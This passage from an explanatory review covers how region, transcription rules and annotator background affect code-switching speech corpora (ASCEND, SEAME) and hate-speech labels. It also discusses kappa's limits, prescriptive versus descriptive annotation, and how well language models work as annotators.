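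Their main measure counts each Chinese character and each English word as one unit, then divides the number of wrong, missing and extra units by the number of units in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "wǒ yào qù school" (three characters and one word) and the model produces "wǒ yào qù skull", the error rate is 25%. Doğruöz and colleagues call this "match error rate". They ran the code from *ASCEND* (Lovenia, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2021), which calls it "mixed error rate", a more accurate name.

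| Tested on | First learned from | Error rate, trained on ASCEND | Error rate, trained on SEAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCEND | Mandarin | 26.40 | 55.40 |
| ASCEND | English | 30.33 | 61.23 |
| SEAME | Mandarin | 65.77 | 32.26 |
| SEAME | English | 64.39 | 31.74 |

Models trained on the other corpus made about twice as many errors, in both directions.

#### Where the recordings come from

Doğruöz and colleagues present this as a comparison of Hong Kong (ASCEND) with Singapore (SEAME). The review's table swaps the two locations, but the papers on the corpora support the version in the text, although both corpora include speakers from elsewhere. Lovenia and colleagues recorded ASCEND in Hong Kong, but their 23 speakers were students from Hong Kong, Taiwan and several regions of mainland China. Lyu and colleagues recorded 77 people in Singapore and 20 in Malaysia, and each country supplied about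 15 hours of the selected speech. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Mandarin-English Code-Switching in South-East Asia* (2015), the published version of SEAME, has 156 speakers, over 60% of them Singaporean and the rest Malaysian.

So the comparison is really between students in Hong Kong, many of them from elsewhere, and young people in Singapore and Malaysia.

#### Other explanations for the gap

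Region probably explains part of the gap. SEAME's speakers end phrases with particles such as "lah", use words from other Chinese dialects such as "pai-seh" (sorry), and shorten "semester" to "sem". These would rarely appear in the training data of a model trained on conversations in Hong Kong.

But the corpora also differ in ways unrelated to region. Half of ASCEND's utterances are entirely Chinese and another 23% entirely English, while Lyu and colleagues kept only mixed ones in SEAME. The Linguistic Data Consortium added transcripts of SEAME's single-language passages in December 2015, and Doğruöz and colleagues don't say which version they used. The version could matter a lot, because they cite a 2020 study by Shah and colleagues in which models that did well on mixed speech did badly on single-language speech, and vice versa. A model trained on SEAME's mixed sentences might fail on ASCEND's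 Chinese ones wherever the speakers came from.

The transcribers also followed different rules. ASCEND's transcribers wrote every filler as "ah", "oh" or "um", while SEAME's transcripts keep particles such as "leh" and "hoh". A model can therefore be marked wrong for a sound it recognized correctly but transcribed in the other corpus's style.

SEAME would allow a cleaner test of how much region matters, because its Singaporean and Malaysian interviews come from one project with one set of transcription rules. A model could be trained on the interviews from one country and tested on those from the other.

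#### What the experiment leaves out

Doğruöz and colleagues varied where the speakers live, but they didn't compare transcribers of different backgrounds or test anyone's skill. A professional company transcribed ASCEND. Their result is a reason to doubt that a corpus from one region represents another, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes a transcriber from Hong Kong would make with Singaporean speech. Researchers could measure that by giving the same SEAME recordings to transcribers from both cities and having a Singaporean linguist check the differences.

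### Perfect agreement on wrong labels

Researchers who say nothing about their annotators often report a high kappa instead, but annotators can agree and still be wrong. In an invented example, 30 of 100 comments are insulting, 20 of them only because of words from one dialect. Three annotators who don't know the dialect label those 20 as harmless and the other 80 correctly, so their kappa is 1 even though 20 comments are mislabeled.

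All three give the same labels, so kappa is 1, yet they have missed two-thirds of the insults.

Now replace some of them with people who know the dialect and label everything correctly. For three annotators, Fleiss' kappa and the majority vote come out like this:

| Annotators who know the dialect | Fleiss' kappa | Insults found by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1.00 | 10 of 30 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.52 | 10 of 30 |
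| 2 of 3 | 0.63 | 30 of 30 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |

Adding one competent annotator cuts kappa almost in half and leaves the merged labels as bad as before, because the other two outvote her on all 20 comments. A project that removes whoever disagrees most with the others would remove her. The researchers in the Arabic sexism project had a better reason than disagreement to tighten their selection, because they also knew where their participants came from.

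Hidden test items don't solve this if the people who write them don't know the dialect either. All three original annotators would get full marks on twenty test items that contained no dialect insults. Researchers can fix this by having someone who demonstrably knows the dialect label a sample, then examining the comments that person labels differently from everyone else.

### When annotators follow a rule book

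A serious objection to asking every corpus for representative annotators is that many labels aren't meant to report what a community thinks. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, where researchers want annotators' own views, much as in a survey, from prescriptive annotation, where researchers write one view into the guidelines and want everyone to apply it. A social media company that trains a filter on its own content policy needs prescriptive labels, whatever the annotators think of the policy.

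Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter by assigning 60 people at random to three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
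| Whether the post meets the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Given detailed guidelines, 20 people with presumably varied opinions gave nearly the same labels. If guidelines can produce that much agreement, it matters much less whether annotators are typical of their community, because their labels need to follow the guidelines rather than match the community's judgments. Merging the labels is also less of a problem, since a disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear.

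Annotators still have to understand the text. Someone told to flag every insult based on religion will miss one in a dialect they can't read, however good the rules are. Prescriptive projects therefore need evidence of annotators' language skill as much as descriptive ones do, though they have less need for a pool that matches the population by age or gender.

Röttger and colleagues advise working with varied annotators even under the prescriptive approach, because no guidelines cover every case and annotators use their own judgment in the gaps. They also warn that whoever writes the guidelines decides which belief goes into the data, and may ignore people outside the majority. A reader who wants to know whose view a prescriptive corpus contains should look first at who wrote its guidelines.

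Some questions can't have a rule book of this kind, because the answer is how the community reacts. Whether a comment contains a word from a fixed list is a prescriptive question, but whether people in Casablanca would take the comment as an insult is a descriptive one. Other descriptive questions are whether a mixed Korean-English sentence sounds natural and which language a bilingual user expects in a reply. All four premises matter for descriptive questions.

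Many projects fall between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. Röttger and colleagues gave their third group a question about criteria and a short definition, and its members agreed no more than people who gave their personal opinion. The guidelines for the Arabic sexism corpus define sexism and describe eight types, which is prescriptive, but the researchers wanted to capture how each community judges sexism, which is descriptive. The annotators' kappa was 0.53. When all three Moroccan annotators call a comment sexist, their labels may reflect the researchers' definition, their own view or both.

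### Language models as annotators

Language models now do some of this labelling, and on rule-based tasks they come close to people. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), when models and people use identical written instructions, they agree more on texts where people agree with each other and less where people don't. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the best model's agreement with human annotators was 0.794, compared with 0.872 between humans. Judgments about a community are harder to check. In the Arabic sexism project, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the majority label slightly better than classifiers trained on the corpus, but it often flagged religious advice about modest dress that the annotators had accepted. On Moroccan comments it agreed with the two stricter annotators 83–85% of the time and with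 the more lenient one 73% of the time. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 older models on Bangla hate speech and found their labels unstable when only the wording of the prompt or the identity assigned to the model changed. Newer models may be more stable, but their labels still aren't the judgments of any particular person. If researchers tell a model to answer as a Moroccan woman, they get its prediction of what such a woman would say. To check that prediction, they have to ask Moroccan women, and readers then need to know who those women were and how well they knew the dialect.
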